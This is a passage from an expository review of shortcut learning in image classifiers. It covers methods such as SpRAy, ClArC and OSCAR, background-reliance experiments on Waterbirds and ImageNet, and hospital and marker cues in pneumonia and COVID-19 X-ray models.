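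SpRAy can also rank classes by how strongly their maps divide into groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horse ranked first of the 20 classes and boat second. A person still has to interpret the groups, because the eigenvalues don't show whether a group is based on a tag or a rider.

### The network's shortcut in aeroplane pictures

The neural network had seemed the more reliable of the two models. But its attribution maps for aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps, and a small group of these maps had high scores along the top and bottom edges of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

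The network had learned to treat padding added during routine image preparation as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square inputs, so software scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the border pixels. A wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight therefore gained plain blue strips above and below.

To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Filling the strips with random noise lowered it most, a random plain colour less, and sky blue least. On pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, while noise, mirrored content and cropping lowered it. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, with strips at the top and bottom, than for the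 roughly 900 portrait pictures, with strips at the sides. This fits the explanation, since photos of the sky usually have plain blue at the top and bottom.

The padding was a weaker cue than the source tag. Most of the evidence for an aeroplane still came from the aeroplane itself, and the experiment measured changes in the score rather than the number of mistakes. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might detect aeroplanes in footage of empty sky, but they did not test this. Still, the padding is better evidence than the tag that neural networks learn shortcuts of this kind, and it shows that a person can miss one even after looking through many maps.

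### Searching ImageNet

ImageNet has more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes, too many to compare the eigenvalues of each class by hand. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) replaced this comparison with a score that is high when the groups of maps are compact and far apart. For VGG-16, a standard image network, they ranked the classes by this score and inspected the most suspicious ones.

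They found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes. Mannequin heads also counted as evidence for "stole" (a kind of shawl), and bare upper bodies as evidence for "swimming trunks".

The ranking helps narrow the search but doesn't reliably identify which classes contain suspicious cues. Anders and colleagues checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the score was little better than chance, and even low-scoring classes sometimes contained such a cue. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were good pictures of trunks, and the upper bodies came third.

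A test with handwritten digits showed that SpRAy can also miss a cue. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. When they gave every test picture that colour, the network trained with coloured eights often mistook other digits for eights, but the score for its maps was close to zero.

### Removing a known cue

Anders and colleagues also developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a pair of methods for reducing a network's reliance on a cue. The first, augmentative ClArC, adds the cue to pictures of other classes and continues training. If a watermark appears on trucks, dogs and teapots, it no longer helps predict the label.

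They tried this on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the results on pictures to which they had added the cue. When every picture carried the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, the accuracy of a network that had received ordinary extra training collapsed, while the corrected network recovered to about 50%. The correction also clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons. It brought almost no improvement for the garbage truck watermark, but adding that watermark had done little harm in the first place, which shows that a cue can stand out in the maps and still cause few errors.

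The second method, projective ClArC, needs no further training of the network. It looks for a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the cue. To find it, Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate pictures with the cue from pictures without it, and take the direction v, of length 1, along which the two sets differ. They then insert a step that replaces the activations a with

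a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz),

where z is the average activation for pictures without the cue. The step sets the amount of v to its usual value in clean pictures and leaves everything else alone. If a = (3, 5), z = (2, 1) and v = (0, 1), for example, the result is (3, 1).

One test used ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi, which are benign moles. A network that treats a band-aid as a sign of a benign mole could miss a cancer. Anders and colleagues added the band-aid direction to the activations for every picture. At one layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96. In a similar test with the mannequin heads, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the projection raised it to 0.87.

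These recoveries are less impressive than they look, because the test adds the same direction that the projection removes, so the projection would largely undo the change whatever v represented. At the input layer of the skin network, v did not represent the band-aids properly, but the probability still recovered from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognise the problem and use LRP maps to check what v represents. In a deeper layer, the maps for v did concentrate on the band-aids.

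Their test on unaltered photographs of faces was less successful. A network that classified people as male or female had learned to treat shirt collars as a sign of a man. At the deepest layer they tried, suppressing the collar direction corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it introduced errors for 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women the network had classified correctly. Because the network had been right 94% of the time, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell. The direction came only from pictures of men and did not transfer well to women, and in one picture it responded to a pearl necklace.

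Both versions of ClArC require that someone has already found the cue and has examples with and without it. The projective version also assumes that the cue's direction is separate from those of the features the network should use.

### Pruning cues that nobody has seen

People often use networks they did not train, without access to the training data. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, use the horse tag to illustrate this problem. If none of the user's pictures has a source tag, every attribution map will highlight the horse and rider, and the user will reasonably conclude that the network is sound. The network may then classify a picture of a cat as "horse" because the picture has a tag.

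Their remedy is to weaken whatever the user's data do not exercise. For a neuron with activation a, the method chooses a factor c that minimises

E[a²](1 − c)² + λc²,

where E[a²] is the average of a² over the user's pictures. The first term keeps the explanations for those pictures close to the original ones, and the second reduces the network's sensitivity in general, with a strength λ. The solution is c = E[a²]/(E[a²] + λ). With λ = 1, a horse neuron with E[a²] = 9 keeps 90% of its output, while a tag neuron that never fires on the user's pictures drops to zero. Since one neuron may respond to both horses and tags, a refined version applies the same rule to combinations of neurons that tend to vary together.

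Linhardt and colleagues tested this with up to 700 correctly classified clean pictures per class. In one experiment, 70% of the handwritten eights in the training data had a small mark in the corner. When every test digit had the mark, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy, and pruning recovered nearly all of that loss. On skin lesions with coloured patches, the refined version was the only method to improve accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, though it did not fully remove the effect. Retraining the network on the clean lesion pictures made almost no difference, so a cue can survive further training on data that lack it.

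Pruning did not help with the grey border around mountain bikes, which appeared in only 2.8% of the training pictures of that class. No method improved on the original network there. Pruning can also remove useful features that are missing from the user's sample. The user can measure the resulting loss on clean pictures but not the gain on pictures with an unknown cue, so Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5%.

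The user doesn't need to know what the cue is, but does need a varied set of pictures that don't contain it. If tags were common in the user's data, the tag neuron would fire and the rule would preserve the neuron.

### Correcting a classifier from a written description

*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method called LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment. An expert describes in words how to recognise each class, and a large vision-language model applies the descriptions to individual pictures.

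The method first selects the training pictures on which the small classifier is most confident. This assumes that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident answers. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the pictures selected this way contained the spurious cue, compared with 25% of a random sample. The method then computes an attribution map for each selected picture and divides the positive scores into a few regions. GPT-4o receives the picture, the regions and the expert's description, and assesses whether each region is relevant to the class. A second prompt turns each assessment into a yes or no.

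The rejected regions form a mask A, with Aᵢ = 1 for pixels the classifier should ignore and 0 for the rest. Further training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty, which for one picture is

λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)².

Here xᵢ is pixel i, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when small changes to a masked pixel would change the predictions.

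Koebler and colleagues built two medical image tests, each with a strong spurious cue. In the X-rays, 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones had an added "L" or "R" tag. In the 3,600 skin lesion pictures, half of the benign lesions had coloured bandages next to them, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and cue because an average can hide failures on arthritic knees with a tag or malignant lesions with a bandage.

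The method raised the accuracy of the worst group in both tests without lowering overall accuracy. An older method, which balances the groups by discarding data, raised the worst group's accuracy even more in the knee test but greatly lowered overall accuracy. The older method also required every picture to be labeled for whether the cue was present.

The result depends on the quality of the vision-language model. In a comparison of three models, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.16 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with GPT-5 and 0.09 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini flagged a region as spurious, it was right only 42% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-5.

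Anders and colleagues had objected to penalties of this kind because a network's attribution map can change while its predictions stay the same. A cleaner map after training would therefore prove little. The gains in worst-group accuracy are stronger evidence because accuracy is measured on the predictions.

The expert must be able to say what the classifier should look at, but does not have to know the shortcut in advance or mark individual pictures. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who recognise a condition by intuition can find it hard to say what the classifier should look at. For skin lesions, the instruction was in effect to keep the lesion and reject everything else, which also removed shadows and reflections that nobody had listed. This kind of mask would not help with a cue on the lesion itself, such as a colour cast from one clinic's camera, because the cue and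 the lesion would occupy the same pixels.

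## Animals recognised by their backgrounds

The source tag and the padding were peculiar to one photo collection, but every photograph has a background, so backgrounds are a much more general cue. The best-known example is a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow behind them, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers placed images of animals on other backgrounds and counted the errors.

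### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which recreates the cow and camel problem with real photographs. They cut birds out of one collection of pictures, which includes an exact outline of every bird, and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

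Bird and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 97.3% of test pictures right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average is high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which imitates an ordinary held-out test. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average, so a 40% error rate on them would lower it by only half a point.

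The network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions, without learning a rule that worked on new pictures of waterbirds in forests.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all pictures, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

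min_θ max_g (average loss on group g),

where θ stands for the network's weights. They tried both methods with the usual settings, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with training stopped early.

| Setting | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
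| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With early stopping, ordinary training came close to the background-only rule. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' theoretical result that a network learns the background early and loses it slowly. Group DRO did best when the network could not memorise the training set, because it then had to learn a rule that also covered the exceptions.

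Some of the errors may instead come from the imbalance between the two classes. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, and a network that defaults to "landbird" in unclear cases would also do badly on waterbirds in forests. Group DRO also requires somebody to label the background of every training picture. Sagawa and colleagues tuned their methods on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and they point out that tuning would be harder and noisier without one.

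Researchers deliberately built a 95% correlation between bird type and background into Waterbirds, so results on this dataset show how a network responds to that correlation rather than how much networks rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

### Taking ImageNet pictures apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured this on ImageNet. They grouped many of its categories into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test pictures of each. ImageNet supplies a rectangle around the object in many of its pictures, and a program called GrabCut traced the object's outline. With these they made several altered versions of each picture:

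- the background alone, with the object's rectangle covered by repeated strips of the surroundings
- the object on a background from another picture of the same class
- the object on a background from a randomly chosen class
- the object on a background from the next class in the list, so that the background is always misleading

They deliberately did not use a neural network to fill the gap left by the object, because the network might have learned that insects sit on flowers and filled the gap with an insect.

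The table gives the results for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on only the nine classes and the other on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Test pictures | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background alone | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
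| Object on a background of a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The difference between the last two rows is the fair measure of how much each network relies on the background. It is 14.3 percentage points for the first network and 6.0 for the second. Comparing the last row with the unaltered pictures would exaggerate the effect, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and somewhat lowers accuracy by itself. Even with a background of the right class, the two networks lost 6.4 and 13.9 points. Across all the architectures that Xiao and colleagues tested, the difference was 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 after training on ImageNet.

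The two networks were about equally accurate when the background was random. The one trained on nine classes had the larger difference because its accuracy rose more when the background matched. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces reliance on backgrounds. Training on finer categories shrank the difference by only 2.3 points, although these had seemed a likely reason because the surroundings hardly help to distinguish one breed of dog from another. Training on more pictures of the same classes did not noticeably change the difference.

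Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40% to 50% accuracy, even on unaltered pictures, so the surroundings carry a lot of information about the class. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the missing rectangle, though. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, apparently because the rectangle's size reveals something about the object.

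Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. They searched for these worst cases, and a typical background does much less harm, although one insect background fooled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects. They also report that about 35% of pictures "require" their background, meaning that the network classified the whole picture correctly but misclassified the object on a random background. Some of these objects must have had a bad cut-out or an especially misleading new background, so 35% is probably too high.

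Training on objects with random backgrounds removed most of the reliance on background. The network then scored only 15% on backgrounds alone. It was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on unaltered pictures, and 22.3 points more accurate on consistently misleading ones. However, it was less accurate on ordinary pictures, where the background helps. In the two examples for which Xiao and colleagues show attribution maps, the retrained network's high scores lie more on the object.

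Across older and newer ImageNet models, the more accurate ones were better at classifying backgrounds alone. But accuracy on objects with changed backgrounds rose faster, and a wrong background tended to reduce accuracy less. Progress on ImageNet up to 2020 therefore did not come only from better use of backgrounds.

### Making the background harder to use

Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds to test their idea that networks rely more on cues that are easy to extract. They first kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background matched the label in training. As the background became more reliable, a ResNet-18 became more accurate on pictures where bird and background matched and much less accurate on pictures where they did not. A statistically optimal classifier would hardly have changed, since the bird was almost always enough to decide the label. The background's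 reliability therefore could not account for its influence.

They then altered the training pictures to make the background less available while keeping its statistical link to the label. They enlarged the bird from 5% to as much as 95%, cut away up to eight cells of a 3 × 3 grid around it, turned the background grey, blurred its fine detail, or covered it with noise. They did at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. With every kind, the networks relied more on the bird, and accuracy on mismatched pictures rose.

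The effect of bird size is the hardest of these results to interpret, because a larger bird is easier to see and also leaves less background. The results with grey backgrounds are more informative because the bird is unchanged, so the improvement must come from changing the background. The training sets also had equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, which rules out the class imbalance that complicates the original Waterbirds result.

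The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and given only a new final layer, though the pretraining helped it. This matters because many developers start from a pretrained network.

Hermann and colleagues checked the result against attribution maps from two networks, one trained with birds at 40% size and the other at 80%. Both received the same test pictures, so any difference between the maps had to come from the networks. The high scores were mainly on the background for the network trained on smaller birds, and on the bird for the one trained on larger birds. The maps came from four methods: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture; and RISE and Sobol indices, which both hide random parts of the picture and record how the output changes.

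The accuracy figures had already established the shift, and Hermann and colleagues present the maps only as a sanity check on a few pictures. The check still shows that the maps can reflect a known change in what a network relies on, at least when the change is as large as a move from the background to the bird.

### From single pictures to a whole dataset

The researchers knew the spurious cue in Waterbirds. To find unknown cues in a collection with 1,000 classes, researchers need a way to decide whether each feature a network uses belongs to the object.

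In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked crowd workers to judge whether a network's neurons were responding to the object or to something beside it. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". The neurons were those in the last layer before the output that contributed most to each class. For each neuron, the workers saw the five pictures that activated it most strongly, with maps of where it responded. Software could then use the neuron's activation map to mark the same feature in many more pictures, so a few judgements for each class covered about 52,000 pictures from 232 classes.

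*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus and colleagues, 2023) also relies on people to make the judgement, but it examines combinations of neurons that vary together instead of single neurons. It then tests whether a spurious feature is harmful, meaning that the feature is enough to produce the class label when the object is missing. For instance, ImageNet classifiers label pictures of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". This standard is stricter than the one in *Salient ImageNet*, because a neuron can respond to fingers without ever changing a prediction.

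Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the rectangles that annotators have already drawn around the objects in ImageNet, so nobody has to judge individual features. The vision transformer turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tokens. The method removes one token at a time and measures that token's influence as the fall in the network's confidence in the correct class. This is an improved form of occlusion, because a transformer accepts a shorter list of tokens and nothing has to replace the one removed.

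Two ratios then compare the influence of the tokens outside the rectangle with that of the tokens inside it. One uses the average influence in each group, and the other uses the largest. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings mattered more than the object, which the method treats as a sign of a spurious correlation.

Suppose a rectangle contains 50 tokens with an average influence of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.04. Of the 146 tokens outside, two lie on a watermark and have an influence of 0.12 each, while the others have none. The average outside is 0.24/146, or about 0.0016, so the ratio of the outside average to the inside average is 0.16, which gives no sign of a shortcut. The ratio of maxima is 0.12/0.04 = 3, which reveals the watermark's influence.

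The method scores each picture rather than producing a countable list of features. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues found in ImageNet experiments that networks with the same architecture differed substantially in how much they relied on surroundings, depending on how they had been trained. In certain classes, several networks relied strongly on surroundings for many pictures, and common sources of this reliance included watermarks and background artefacts.

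The method is better suited to watermarks than to natural backgrounds. If the sea covers 100 tokens, removing one leaves 99 that provide the same cue, so the confidence may hardly change even if the network depends on the sea. The rectangle is also a crude measure of shortcut use. Grass between a cow's legs counts as part of the cow, and any reliance on the area outside the rectangle counts as an error, even when the network may be right to use that context.

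### Silhouettes and newer models

Most of the accuracy figures above come from networks that were standard around 2020. In a much larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on shape rather than backgrounds. They used 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), they showed black silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and pictures filled with many small copies of an object. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

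None of these conditions puts an object in the wrong surroundings, so the study does not measure reliance on backgrounds. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* has the same limitation. It tested five leading networks on objects that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. When the shape was visible only as an outline, the networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People who were asked to go by shape were right in 87% of trials, though their task was not identical to the networks'. The networks named neither cue in about 38% of trials, which suggests that they were poor at recognising shape as well as biased towards texture.

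Weak shape recognition could still make a network more dependent on backgrounds, because the network would get less information from an animal's shape when the shape and background conflict. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides some evidence for this link. It tests networks on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements, so only the overall shape distinguishes the two objects. Models that did well on these pairs also tended to rely more on the foreground in a separate test. This is a correlation across models, and better training could have improved both abilities independently.

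*How Far Is Too Far?*, from November 2026, varies the surroundings directly by placing objects on backgrounds that are more or less related to them. It also includes control pictures of the object alone on plain black, plain white, or noise with roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural scenes. These controls help separate two effects that Xiao and colleagues' main comparison combines. The usual habitat is helping if an animal is easier to recognise there than on a neutral background, and an unrelated scene is misleading the network if the animal is harder to recognise there than on a neutral background. Using three control backgrounds is sensible because none is truly neutral. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 correctly answered "insect" for the background with the insect removed, but got the insect wrong when it appeared on plain black.

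## Medical scan models that recognised the source of the image

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital that produced it. The patient's position and the machine's settings vary between hospitals, and so does the laterality marker, a letter or metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. If a disease is more common at one hospital than another, a network can improve its score at detecting the disease by recognising the hospital.

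### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described an early case of a model that recognised the source of its images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

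Researchers trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

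The network did much better on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH scans than on either collection alone. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the scans without pneumonia did. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan was therefore enough to give an AUC of 0.861. The network did no worse on the Indiana scans than within each hospital, so the drop from its AUC of 0.931 on the combined scans mainly shows how inflated that figure was.

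To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new scans from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on scans from Indiana.

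Another network, trained to identify the hospital each scan came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Activation maps divided each scan into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH scans, an average of 36 regions per scan were each sufficient to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal markers had a particularly strong influence, but cropping them out would have left many other cues.

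A model developed for a single hospital can still have this problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

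### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks in the same way on two datasets.

| Dataset | Scans without COVID-19 | Scans with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 112,120 from NIH | 408 from publications and websites |
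| Second | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

The first dataset is modelled on those used to train the published detectors. Its positive and negative scans came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The cow and camel pictures included some exceptions to the usual pairing of animal and background.

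DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out scans from the dataset used for training, but 0.76 and 0.70 on scans from the other dataset. Since chance is 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in one case and 60% in the other. Networks trained on the second dataset also did badly on scans from the first, although the researchers had expected the second to contain fewer shortcuts because its scans came from a single region.

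DeGrave and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gap. One was the size of the network, but simpler models did not reduce the gap. The other was the difference in standards between the two sources of positive scans. Publications tend to show clear cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap persisted when they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

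### What the maps highlighted

For the attribution maps they used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here x′ is a random COVID-negative scan from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the line from x′ to the scan x. Using many real scans as baselines avoids the problem with a single black baseline, which would give black pixels zero attribution.

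The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear. They also often highlighted laterality markers, and in the first dataset they highlighted arrows and other annotations found only in the positive source. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. In one positive scan, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

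DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps with a second method, CycleGAN. It trains one network, G, to make negative scans look positive and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish generated scans from real ones, which pushes G and F to produce realistic scans. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x discourages changes that F cannot undo. Comparing a scan with its altered version shows what distinguishes the two sources.

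The scans that CycleGAN generated had cloudier or clearer lungs, so there was some real evidence of disease to learn. They also had different markers, annotations and borders. CycleGAN finds differences between sets of images, whether or not the COVID-19 detectors use them. The detectors classified the generated scans as the opposite class, but this does not show which changes caused them to do so.

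The researchers edited individual features and measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The probabilities in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Edit | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative scan given the marker from a positive scan | −13.86 to −0.01 | 0.0001% to 50% |
| Positive scan given the marker from a negative scan | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
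| Negative scan with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% |

In a control test of 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect than the real edit. The marker and the shoulder position clearly influenced the output, but the positive scan stayed positive without its marker, so the network must have used other evidence as well. These single examples also do not show how many errors each cue causes.

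### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Testing a model on scans from another hospital, a standard precaution, can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals, and that differences in positioning were similar in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, although they did not measure how much of the accuracy on unfamiliar scans came from sex, beam direction or positioning.

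The direction of the beam probably did not help in this case. In the second dataset, the beam went from front to back in 58% of scans from the positive source and 5% of those from the negative source. In the first dataset, the shares were 26% and 40%, so a rule learned from one dataset would have been misleading in the other.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. A "detective" is a network that responds to one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If it can separate the positive scans from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can detect only the cues for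 which someone has built a detective.

### Why a single map is hard to judge

When an attribution map highlights a source tag beside a horse, the shortcut is easy to spot. Shortcuts in medical scans can be harder to spot because they may lie within a medically relevant region. For example, high attribution scores on the lungs could reflect disease or the contrast settings of one hospital's scanner.

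Zech and colleagues discuss chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If a network used the tube to detect collapsed lungs, its attribution map would show high scores on the chest, and it might do well at every hospital because the treatment is the same everywhere. But it could miss patients who have just arrived at an emergency department and do not have a tube yet.

Some cues are also invisible to clinicians. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can identify sex and race from brain scans, while clinicians generally cannot. If a network uses such a cue to diagnose a disease, an expert looking at the attribution map cannot recognise it.

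### Comparing rankings across a dataset

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, avoids this problem by comparing the maps of three models instead of asking a person to interpret them. It tests whether a model relies on cues linked to a chosen attribute, such as the patient's sex:

1. Take the model under test and train two others. The baseline model learns the same diagnosis from data in which it is about equally common in both sexes. The attribute model learns to predict sex.
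2. Compute an attribution map from each model for every test image. The main experiments use Grad-CAM.
3. Divide the maps into the same set of regions, average the scores in each region, and rank the regions, with 1 for the most important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the test images, which gives each model a single profile for the whole dataset.
5. Measure how closely the profiles agree.
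6. Calculate how much each region contributes to the agreement, and draw the results as a map.

The fifth step uses three correlations. The pairwise correlation compares the test model's profile directly with the attribute model's. The partial correlation first removes from both profiles whatever a linear formula can predict from the baseline's profile, then compares what is left. The deviation-based correlation removes it only from the test model's profile. If r is the pairwise correlation and T, A and B stand for the test, attribute and baseline models, the partial correlation is

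(r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

Suppose three models rank five regions of a chest X-ray, and the diagnosis is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| Region | Baseline | Test model | Attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lungs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outer lung edges | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Heart | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Breast tissue | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For five ranks without ties, the correlation is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences. The test model has a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute model and 0.6 with the baseline, and those two models are uncorrelated, so the partial correlation is 0.8/√0.64 = 1. Wherever the test model differs from the baseline, it moves towards the attribute model.

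The pairwise correlation alone could mislead. If the baseline ranks were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the test model's 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and the attribute model's 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the pairwise correlation would again be 0.8. But the partial correlation would be −0.05, because the two models' ranks are similar only to the extent that both resemble the baseline's.

A bright region on the contribution map may be one that the model gives little weight. In the table's example, breast tissue and the outer lung edges each account for 40% of the partial correlation. Breast tissue contributes because both models rank it higher than the baseline would predict, and the lung edges contribute because both models rank them lower.

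### What OSCAR detected

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on blond hair and gender in photographs of faces, pleural effusion and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. They gave the test models very unbalanced data. Of the 10,000 chest X-rays, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, 25 showed women without one, and 25 showed men with one.

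With ResNet-50 networks, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for faces, 0.90 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers added examples from the small groups, the correlation fell and accuracy in the worst group rose. When these groups made up 40% of the training data, the correlation was near zero for chest X-rays and negative for faces. This drop is better evidence than the high values alone, because it shows that the measure changes with the strength of the shortcut.

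A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the patient's sex from a network's internal activations. For chest X-rays, the classifier's AUC was 0.924 with the unbalanced ResNet-50 and 0.909 with the balanced one, although the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst-performing group. A network can therefore encode a patient's sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

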